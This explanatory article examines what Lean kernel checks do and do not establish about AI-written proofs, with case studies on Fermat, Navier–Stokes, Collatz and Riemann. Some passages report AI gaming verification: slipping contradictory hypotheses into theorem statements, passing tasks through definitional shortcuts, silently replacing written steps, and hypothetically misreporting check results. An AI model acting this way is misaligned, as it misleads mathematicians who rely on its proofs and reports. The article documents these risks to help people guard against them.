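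Their program reads a Flagmatic certificate and builds a proof from it. Lean's kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs, then checks the result. An AI system, Claude Code, helped write much of the program, but nobody has to trust the program or the certificate. If a matrix or a density is wrong, the proof fails.

The proof shows that a matrix is positive semidefinite by factoring it as LDLᵀ, where D is diagonal with nonnegative entries. For the Mantel matrix, L has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and the diagonal of D is 1/2 and 0. Lean checks the factorization by multiplying the matrices exactly.

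Lean also checks that the list of graphs is complete. For the two largest certificates, it goes through all 1,024 graphs on five numbered vertices and checks that a given renumbering turns each one into one of the listed graphs. An unverified script finds the renumberings, so they act as a small certificate themselves.

These checks need a lot of memory. On a desktop computer, the file for Mantel's theorem took 16 seconds and 2.4 gigabytes of memory, while the one for the pentagon bound took 44 minutes and 42 gigabytes. The reader still has to confirm that the final Lean statement matches the theorem. To make this easier, the statement lists the edges of the target graph and uses none of the automatically generated names.

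All seven certificates use graphs with at most five vertices, while Flagmatic can handle ordinary graphs with up to eight. Three of the seven bounds also follow from Turán's theorem, which was already in Lean's mathematical library. The Lean development doesn't yet cover 3-graphs, so it can't check the results of Falgas-Ravry and Vaughan. Another team has used Lean to verify new bounds with a related method for graphs with few edges, but Jeong and colleagues note that some of those proofs explicitly assume the link to the semidefinite programming certificates.

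## What does "checked in Lean" show about a proof written by AI?

"Checked in Lean" means a computer accepted a proof of a statement written in the Lean language. If that statement matches the theorem in a paper, the theorem is true, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. But the Lean statement may differ from the one in the paper, and the Lean proof may follow a different argument. Someone has to compare the two versions, and AI systems now produce very large amounts of Lean code.

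### Statements, proofs and the kernel

A Lean theorem has a name, a statement and a proof. Here is a short one:

`theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

The part before `:=` is the statement. It takes any two propositions P and Q, and a proof h of "P and Q", and concludes "Q and P". The part after `:=` is the proof. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair of proofs, so h.1 is the proof of P and h.2 is the proof of Q. Pairing them with h.2 first gives a proof of "Q and P".

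Lean treats each statement as a type and each proof as an object of that type. *Propositions and Proofs*, a chapter of Theorem Proving in Lean 4, introduces this idea as "propositions as types". To check a proof, Lean works out the object's type and compares it with the statement. For example, if h is a proof of P ∧ Q, Lean accepts ⟨h.2, h.1⟩ as a proof of Q ∧ P. It rejects ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ because the first item is a proof of P where the statement requires a proof of Q.

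The kernel makes the final comparison. People and AI systems rarely write out the full proof it checks. They write commands called tactics, which tell Lean to simplify an expression or go through a list of cases, and other parts of Lean turn these commands into a complete proof. Lean can also export the finished proof so that a different kernel can check it.

### What an axiom audit reveals

Lean's editor shows blue double check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the marks appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier result that nobody has proved. A writer can put the word `sorry` in place of a proof and fill in the proof later. Until then, Lean treats the missing result as an axiom.

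The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from earlier results. Three of them are standard and harmless:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, as a clock face does with 1:00 and 13:00.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that isn't empty.

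If the list includes `sorryAx`, part of the proof is missing. An auditor can use this to catch placeholders like those in the 19 compiled proofs that Gusev and Bernal Neira mention. Any other name on the list usually means someone has added an assumption. That can be legitimate, for example when a proof relies on a published theorem that is too hard to formalise. But Rute (2025) warned in a Lean discussion forum that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

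An axiom audit doesn't check for assumptions in the theorem's statement. Rute describes a simple trick in which an AI puts contradictory conditions at the start of a theorem. For example, if a theorem begins "let n be a whole number greater than 5 and less than 3", any conclusion can be proved, because no such n exists. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, and the list of axioms could be empty. Rute had seen few such tricks by the end of 2025.

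The list can also change when nobody has edited the file. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers for which Lean 4.35.0 lists two axioms and Lean 4.36.0 lists all three standard ones. The theorem means the same in both releases, but the newer one finds a different proof of a routine intermediate fact.

### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained how to interpret such claims in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He recommends asking four questions about any Lean project, particularly one written by AI:

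1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

To illustrate the first question, Buzzard writes a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers. In his version, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, because Lean only checks that the statement is meaningful.

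Nobody could prove this version, so anyone who tried would soon find the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the code required a, b and c to be positive but said "for some n" instead of "for every n". The theorem would then mean only that, for any positive a, b and c, at least one exponent from 3 upwards gives aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The proof takes two lines. If a³ + b³ = c³, then a and b are both smaller than c, so a⁴ + b⁴ is less than c × a³ + c × b³, which equals c⁴. The exponent 4 therefore works whenever 3 doesn't. Lean would accept this proof, and the axiom audit would find nothing wrong.

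A Lean expert can usually compare two statements easily, but some formal statements depend on many definitions. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, contains definitions that human experts have reviewed, but it doesn't yet cover everything. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

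Buzzard thinks the best evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This reasoning works for many possible mistakes. For example, if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, making the statement false and unprovable. But a definition that was too broad could make the theorem easier to prove, and a successful proof would not reveal that.

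### OpenAI's 722 papers

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI said only that the code went with the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that it published whatever was ready. Still, a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume, wrongly, that Lean had checked the main theorem. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a similar case in probability theory, where the Lean code covers only a special case of the result.

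OpenAI's release also included three papers that have since been retracted because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean catches such errors, because three papers picked at random from the 722 would have about a 21% chance of all lacking Lean code. The three retractions may also come from a single mistake.

Buzzard stresses that for many of the papers, people had not yet answered all four questions, though he had no reason to expect bad answers.

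### Compiling the code and matching the statement

The second question is whether the code compiles. Checking this can require a large computer. Buzzard ran out of memory when he first tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Compiling can also be risky, because Lean code can run other commands, such as deleting files. Buzzard therefore uses a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code can do little damage. Old code can also stop compiling after an update. When the owner of Artificial Wasteland checked the site's own 26 Lean files against the four questions, two no longer compiled under the newest release.

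The third question is whether the code proves the statement that the reader has just examined. Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem is only a definition. It gives the statement a name, and a proof would have to come separately. Lean also lets users define their own notation, so code elsewhere in a project can change what a line means. The Lean Language Reference recommends stronger checks when the author might be trying to mislead the reader, and it puts unreviewed AI proofs in this category. It describes four levels:

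| Check | What it establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted this theorem's own proof | An earlier result may lack a proof |
| List of axioms | The listed axioms include no placeholder or extra assumption | Code may have added a theorem without a kernel check |
| Rechecking stored proofs | The stored proofs pass the kernel | Code may have changed what the statement means |
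| Comparator | The proof matches a statement that the user wrote separately | That statement, the kernel or the sandbox may be faulty |

To use Comparator, the user writes the theorem without a proof in a trusted "challenge" file, and the AI supplies a "solution" file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox and exports the finished proof. Outside the sandbox, it runs the proof through the kernel and checks that its theorem matches the one in the challenge file. The settings shown on Reservoir, Lean's package index, also let the user list the permitted axioms and add a second kernel.

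This spares the user from reading the solution, however long it is, but the user still has to get the challenge file right. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one.

### How often are formal statements wrong?

A formal statement is a misformalisation if its meaning differs from that of the informal theorem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of how common these are in Formal Conjectures, a public collection of mostly open problems. By 2 October 2026 the collection held 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. That is about one fix for every seven statements, but it isn't an error rate, because one statement may have needed several fixes and other mistakes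 may remain.

The second comes from the researchers' own work. Over ten months, they wrote Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and reviewed every statement in depth. Then they had two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, look for mistakes. The models found nothing of mathematical significance in 32 cases and mistakes in the Lean statements in 11. In the other seven, the published theorem itself was missing a necessary assumption.

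The missing assumptions were mostly trivial. For example, one theorem gives an upper bound that includes the logarithm of a number ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and so is the bound, which is impossible because the bounded quantity is positive. The authors obviously meant ℓ to be at least 2. A human reader would fill in that assumption without noticing, but a Lean statement has to include it.

The figure of 11 out of 50 is striking because the people involved were experienced, careful and in no hurry, and had started with the easiest cases. Of the 207 papers they considered, they rated 74 in the two hardest categories, and none of those is among the 50. But the study also suggests that AI systems are good at finding these mistakes. The researchers corrected all 11 statements before releasing them, and no other misformalisations had come to light when they wrote.

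They instructed the models that if they find a simple proof or disproof of a theorem that took experts a long paper, the formal statement is probably wrong. This test would catch both Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem and the one with "for some n". It works less well for a statement that is only slightly weaker than the original and just as hard to prove.

Something similar happened on a small scale with the 26 files behind Artificial Wasteland. Six kernels accepted all of them, but 13 statements on the website were stronger than what the files proved. The owner has since corrected the pages.

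### The written proof of the Navier–Stokes result

The formal statement can be right even when the Lean proof differs from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that this happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours finding the proof, and writing and checking the Lean version took another 17.

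In a simple opening example, Bastounis and colleagues gave an AI model a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorizes the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the polynomial equals 1. They asked the model to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The claim is true and Lean checked the new proof, but the original argument is still wrong.

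Lean code can depart from the written proof whenever an AI system revises the code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks whether the code proves the theorem, but nothing checks whether it follows the written argument. If a written step is wrong, the system can get the code accepted only by replacing that step.

Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the paper and the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof differ. In one, the proof has to reverse a kind of differentiation on a function F that repeats in two directions, and show that the result is not too large. To control m derivatives of the result, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean code uses m + 5.

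Both approaches work. F is a sum of waves, and if its first m + 4 derivatives are bounded, the waves of frequency r have size at most about 1/rᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives of the result multiplies this by rᵐ, and reversing the differentiation can multiply it by another r, which leaves 1/r³. In two dimensions there are roughly r waves of frequency near r, so together they contribute about 1/r², and the total over all frequencies is finite. With m + 5 derivatives, the contributions shrink even faster. F has derivatives of every order, so the proof can use the extra one. The paper claims slightly more than the Lean code proves at this step, but nothing here suggests that the claim is false.

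The other, larger difference is in how the paper and the Lean proof limit the effect of pressure when showing that two solutions must be the same. They split the relevant expression in different ways, and the resulting bounds are hard to compare. The paper cites a known theorem about certain operators, while the Lean proof requires only a simpler fact about them.

Bastounis and colleagues rightly conclude that the Lean check doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. They don't claim to have found an error in the written proof, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is true. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the equations can break down under an outside force can rely on the Lean proof if the formal statement is right. Gusev and Bernal Neira reported in September that outside mathematicians were still reviewing the formal statement along with the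 rest of the paper.

A mathematician who wants to use one of the paper's intermediate results has less evidence that it is correct. For example, only the written argument supports the estimate with m + 4 derivatives. Anyone who reads the paper to learn why the equations break down also has to rely on the written argument. For these purposes, the written proof needs ordinary peer review, as Bastounis and colleagues say.

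Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating every possible mathematical text into a formal language is harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop, and no program can solve it in every case. This result rules out a perfect general translator, but not a careful comparison of two particular proofs. They made such comparisons themselves. An AI model pointed out each of the two differences in a little over three minutes, though confirming them by hand took much longer.

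### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Buzzard's fourth question is whether the proof is valid, and checking this depends on Lean's kernel. In July 2026 the kernel accepted a false proof about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with the help of AI. It contained no placeholders, and Lean's kernel accepted it, as did nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different programming language. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same bug could also have "proved" the conjecture.

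In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes that the kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed a week earlier. The false proof exploited both bugs. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report. The kernel bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic, and an ordinary proof could not have triggered it by accident.

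The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the bug could get past Comparator because Comparator relied on the same kernel. It advises people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

A few days earlier, the developers had fixed another bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system that specialises in cybersecurity to search for more bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz proof. Only two of the five affected people who used Comparator.

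Errors outside the kernel can mislead people too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean's editor displaying its blue check marks beside a very short and obviously bogus proof. The cause was a bug in the way Lean handles text, not in the kernel's rules. Someone who relies on the check marks is trusting other parts of Lean as well as the kernel.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof unless someone asked it to. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he dismisses the apparent examples as publicity stunts. Faulty statements are the more pressing problem, since AI agents have already passed tasks by using shortcuts in definitions, and even careful experts write statements that don't mean what they intended.

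### Are independent kernels worth having?

The Collatz case reopened the old argument about whether proof assistants should store their proofs. Paulson (2026) pointed out in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that storing proofs is mainly supposed to let an independent checker catch the kernel's mistakes. He knew of no case in which one had, and in the Collatz case the independent checker nanoda failed too. He saw stored proofs as a constant burden, carried for the sake of a backup that didn't work when it was needed.

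Two days later, de Moura's postmortem gave a partial answer. Nanoda caught all the additional bugs that Selsam found. Those bugs came from a deliberate search rather than from a proof that people believed, so Paulson's observation about real proofs still stood. But they show that the two kernels often fail in different places. De Moura adds that fooling both at once took two separate bugs, one of which had already been fixed. The current version of nanoda would have caught the false proof.

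Paulson also criticises Lean's kernel for doing too much. It has built-in rules for recursive definitions, and the Collatz bug was rumoured to be in that part of the kernel. Systems such as HOL Light instead derive recursive definitions from a few simple principles, so a mistake in the code that derives them can't produce a false theorem. This takes more work but leaves less code to trust. Lean's developers seem to partly agree, since they are simplifying the kernel's rules and working on smaller kernels.

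### Checkers with their own correctness proofs

Breitner thought the real solution was a checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness. His first, more modest attempt, in July 2026, was to have Claude modify nanoda to justify each step in a simpler logical system based on set theory. Even if the checker had a bug, any proof it accepted would come with its own justification, much like the output of a certifying algorithm. The modified checker handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use, and he gave it up.

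His next checker, con-leche, has a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026), the proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts can be interpreted as sets. A contradiction has no such interpretation, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one. The checker gets through all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

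The guarantee still assumes that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a consistent system as strong as Lean can't prove its own consistency. The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a mistake through, although other kernels can check the proof too. The proof covers con-leche's source code but not the compiler that turns it into a running program.

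To reduce the last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same method. A compiler bug that affects one of the two programs is very unlikely to affect the other in the same way, so a proof that passes both has strong support.

Since October 2026, Lean has come with four additional kernels: con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean. A proof that lean4lean is correct was then nearly finished. A single command runs all four on a project, along with the official kernel. When a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people trying to check it turned to con-leche.

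These tools make it very unlikely that a false formal statement will pass every check, but they don't check whether it is the right statement. They also work less well on the largest projects. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines of code, while a recent Lean project on the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, a problem in information theory, has more than 50 million. De Moura writes that the current way of passing proofs to external kernels doesn't work at that scale, and some people are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines.

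## Who ran the checks on the best-known machine proofs?

Only a few people ran the checkers on the best-known machine proofs, and everyone else heard the result from them. Some of these checks used computers or software from the company behind the proof.

### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than a grocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. Like the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, it combined a long written argument with a large amount of computation. The *Annals of Mathematics* asked twelve referees to check it. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it, because they had been unable to check all the computer calculations. The journal published the proof in 2005.

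The 99% was the referees' own judgement, not a measured error rate. Hales wanted more certainty, so he started the Flyspeck project, which rewrote the whole proof, including the calculations, for proof assistants. One set of inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours to check. Gamburd dates the formal verification to 2014. In the sixteen years between the original proof and that verification, people who accepted the theorem relied on Hales, his programs and the referees.

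Hales also led the final check of his own proof. This matters less than if he had refereed his own paper, because other people had designed the proof assistants that checked each step.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematicians had accepted Fermat's Last Theorem for three decades when Anthropic produced a Lean proof of it in 2026, so nobody needed the Lean proof to believe the theorem. Anthropic recounts that Andrew Wiles presented the original proof in June 1993, and that two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. People who had believed the announcement had accepted a flawed proof of a true theorem. Wiles spent a year repairing the gap, partly with his former student Richard Taylor.

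For the Lean version, dozens of AI agents wrote 13 million lines of code in 11 days, with occasional instructions from a researcher. They generated about six billion tokens, or word fragments. Anthropic reports that Lean accepted the proof, that the proof uses only the three standard axioms, and that a comparison program matched the theorem's statement with the one in Mathlib.

Anthropic also asked Kevin Buzzard, who leads a community project to formalise the same theorem, to look at the code. When his computer ran out of memory, he told the company that he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile. He writes on the Xena Project blog that Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled. Anthropic's announcement quotes his conclusion that the code proves the theorem from the axioms of mathematics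 alone.

Anthropic chose Buzzard, supplied the machine and published his verdict. He was an obvious person to ask and was free to say no, but the public code is a stronger safeguard because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026. Gamburd, writing soon afterwards, put the number of AI agents behind it at about ten thousand and knew of no complete human reading. People who welcomed the result in the first few days were therefore relying mainly on OpenAI's report that Lean had accepted it. The theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "an incredible accomplishment" in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), written the day after the release. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, was more cautious, saying within a week that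 the problem had "apparently been settled".

Mathematicians often gain confidence in a new proof by talking to its author. Gamburd reports that Tristan Buckmaster explained the main ideas of an earlier, related result to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. OpenAI's proof had no author who could do that, because AI agents had assembled the strategy on a scale no person could supervise.

Outside review was still unfinished more than two months later. On 20 November, *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026), an Agence France-Presse (AFP) story in The Straits Times, reported that mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but that nobody had fully vetted it. The same web page linked to an explainer whose headline described the problem as "cracked by OpenAI".

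### The audit of "Ten Advances"

An earlier set of OpenAI results better shows what human review can add. On 1 August the company released *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*. An internal model had found the arguments and then formalised the main results in Lean. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 reports that their own review project had produced on the ten chapters. They found no confirmed substantive error in any main result.

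People may still not have checked all ten proofs. The audit assesses what the reports support without reworking the mathematics. Some reviewers accepted difficult estimates without deriving them again, and three chapters had only one report each. One reviewer may also have written several reports, and the records don't always show how much AI contributed to them.

Chapter 8 proves an inequality known as Ehrhart's volume conjecture. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and another asked for major ones because several steps were too compressed to check. Neither found an error, but Sienicki and Sienicki classify the verification as incomplete.

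In Chapter 6, an early review reported an error that wasn't there. The formula concerned the probability of failure, which the paper marks with a bar over a letter. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the formula appeared to concern the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, but that was not the formula OpenAI had written. The project withdrew the objection after someone looked at the typeset page.

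Of the ten results, the one in Chapter 7 has the strongest support, because a mathematician, Song, proved a stronger one. The chapter is about finding the point of a regular grid that lies closest to a given target. It shows that in n dimensions, it is hard even to find a point at most n^(1/400) times as far from the target as the closest one. Song's later paper raises this factor to almost n^(1/8). If Song's theorem is correct and uses the same definitions and assumptions, OpenAI's weaker result follows from it, even if OpenAI's own argument has a flaw.

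The Lean files for these results specify Lean 4.32.0, which predates the fix for the kernel bug behind the false Collatz disproof. Ordinary proofs don't trigger that bug, so this is a small worry, and checking the files with a newer kernel would remove it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, the company's mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof. He posted a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines of code. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the code has around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge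 wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, so on the first day no human expert, including him, could vouch for the proof.

The statement was much easier to check than the proof, because Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that a number theorist can read in a few minutes. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or equals −2(n + 1) for some natural number n. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, which made Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem wrong but is correct here, since n = 0 gives −2. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there.

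Volunteers started checking immediately. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded these results at MIT on the day of the announcement:

| Check | Finished (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | 16:43 | No errors |
| Run every module through Lean's kernel again | About 18:17 | Accepted all |
| Run nanoda on the full proof | 19:05 | Accepted, in about 28 minutes on 80 threads |
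| Run con-leche on the full proof | 21:19 | Accepted, in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| Compare the statements using con-leche | 21:19 | All five theorems matched |
| Run lean4lean on every module | About 21:55 | Accepted all |

(Threads are streams of computation that run side by side. The other four theorems include the corresponding statement for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.)

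Sutherland also published the exported proof, so that other people could check it without compiling the code. It is 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 when compressed. Checking it with Comparator, the standard route, takes roughly 100 gigabytes of memory, while con-leche needs about 50. Both amounts are more than an ordinary laptop has, but checking this proof is still far easier than checking the Boolean Pythagorean triples proof.

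No checker found an error in the proof, but three had problems checking it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because the proof contains a kind of definition they didn't support. A newer version of con-leche accepted it. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five modules and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

At 13:55 UTC the next day, volunteers published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities certifying that both the formal statement and the proof were correct. It answers Buzzard's four questions in turn. By the time it was published, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file.

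The accounts differ about how many of the checks had finished. The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November the official kernel was still working through the export, as was the main Comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for. Some volunteers may have been further along than others. Lean's kernel had already accepted every module separately, and other kernels had accepted the whole export, so little doubt remained even with those runs unfinished.

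Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on 21 November that the code had passed four checks at the University of Waterloo, including one with nanoda. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a shorter proof of the same five theorems, in about 76,000 lines. Comparator confirmed its statements and ran it through six kernels in five hours. All six accepted it, which closed the gap left by the unfinished runs.

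A human proof released on the same day as Alpöge's fared worse. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, published a draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had spent 12 years on a broader version of the hypothesis without using AI. The draft ran to more than 900 pages, according to 戴 and 张 (2026), in *黎曼猜想被证明了？*, and the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad had been reviewing it for months. Within eight hours someone using AI had found errors, according to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026). Masullo and Conrad already knew of some gaps and had hoped to spend another year on the draft. Vakil told readers that Masullo would have to resolve the reported problems before mathematicians could accept the proof, according to IANS (2026).

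An expert had spent months on a readable proof, and its correctness remained uncertain. People could be confident in the second proof within two days, although nobody had read it or could yet explain it. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page second draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Until somebody completes such a guide, the case for the theorem rests on the Lean checks.

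### How the news reached the public

Journalists had reason to be careful about the Riemann hypothesis. In August, after Anthropic announced a partial result, Scientific American published an article to correct the impression that AI had solved the whole problem. In November the magazine wrote in a headline that a mathematician "claims to prove" the hypothesis, and described in the summary what a solution "would" mean. In *Anthropic mathematician claims to prove Riemann hypothesis*, Lee (2026) passed the headline and summary on to his readers, adding that he couldn't claim to know the first thing about the subject.

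AFP reported at 20:00 UTC on 20 November that the claim had not been independently verified. Nanoda had accepted the proof an hour earlier on Sutherland's machine, but con-leche had not yet compared the statements, so AFP's caution was reasonable. 戴 and 张, relaying a report in Quanta, were more precise about what remained to be checked. They wrote that independent researchers had compiled the code and were still checking whether it stated the right theorem.

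Later stories lagged further behind. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) was last updated more than seven hours after con-leche had matched the statements, but it did not mention the outside checks. The day after the announcement, about five hours after the joint certification, Romero (2026) wrote in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that it seemed safe to say the hypothesis was true, and linked to Sutherland's page and the joint statement. Less than an hour later, Moon's headline still used "claims" in *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* (2026). On 22 November, 大皖新闻 reported that Alpöge's and Masullo's results both still awaited verification by mathematicians. TechSpot's headline was still tentative around 23 November, in *Math's biggest open problem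 may have fallen to AI* (2026).

"Claims" was accurate in all these headlines, since Alpöge did make the claim. But a reader can't tell from the word whether nobody has checked a proof or dozens of people have.

The wording changed over the following week, as two articles on the technology site Futurism show. On 20 November, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, discussed what would follow if experts confirmed the proof. Eight days later, Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quoted the joint statement's "full confidence" and complained that the proof was incomprehensible. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, describes discussing the proof as an established result on BBC Radio 4. By 4 December, Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on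 the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* stated that the problem "was solved". Hundreds of mathematicians had gone to hear Thorne talk about it in Cambridge three days earlier.

News reports got some details wrong. The Associated Press paraphrased the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that Claude had followed the code and found the proof to be true. This suggests that the system that wrote the proof also approved it, but it was Lean's kernel that approved it. In its report on the Fermat proof, SiliconANGLE described Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, which is an OpenAI model.

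Alpöge's note also overstated the length of the written argument, putting it at more than 250,000 pages, and the Associated Press, Romero, Maier and others repeated the figure. He later admitted that the figure was a joke and that the real length was 60,000 pages, as Landymore reported. Outsiders could not check the length because Alpöge had not released the text, although they could test the claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was far harder to believe.

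### How independent were the checkers?

Even for the Riemann hypothesis, only a tiny fraction of the people who accepted the result ran a check, and most of those ran the same few programs on the same code. If fifty people compile that code and get the same file, this is good evidence that nobody tampered with the file and that no single computer malfunctioned. It is little evidence that Lean's kernel is free of bugs, because all fifty would be relying on the same kernel. Kernels that different people wrote separately do provide such evidence, but there were only a handful of them.

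The checks were also less independent of Anthropic than the list of universities suggests. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran theirs with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude had also written con-leche, the fastest checker, and the shortened proof came from Anthropic too. An agent that misreported a result could in principle have misled one mathematician, but misleading everyone would have been hard. Sutherland published his logs and, for each large file, a hash, which is a short code that changes if the file changes. Anyone can download the proof, confirm the hash and run a checker without using Claude. Nanoda and Lean's own kernel, neither of which Anthropic made, also accepted the proof.

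The organisations that endorsed the certification have interests in it. One of them, the Lean Focused Research Organization, develops Lean and benefits when people trust it. Philanthropists helped to set up the organisation, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes one of their gifts, of $5 million. Anthropic offers research grants that could pay for improvements to Lean or Mathlib. These interests are no reason to doubt the Riemann certification, which other people can repeat, but they would matter more for a verdict that outsiders could not test.

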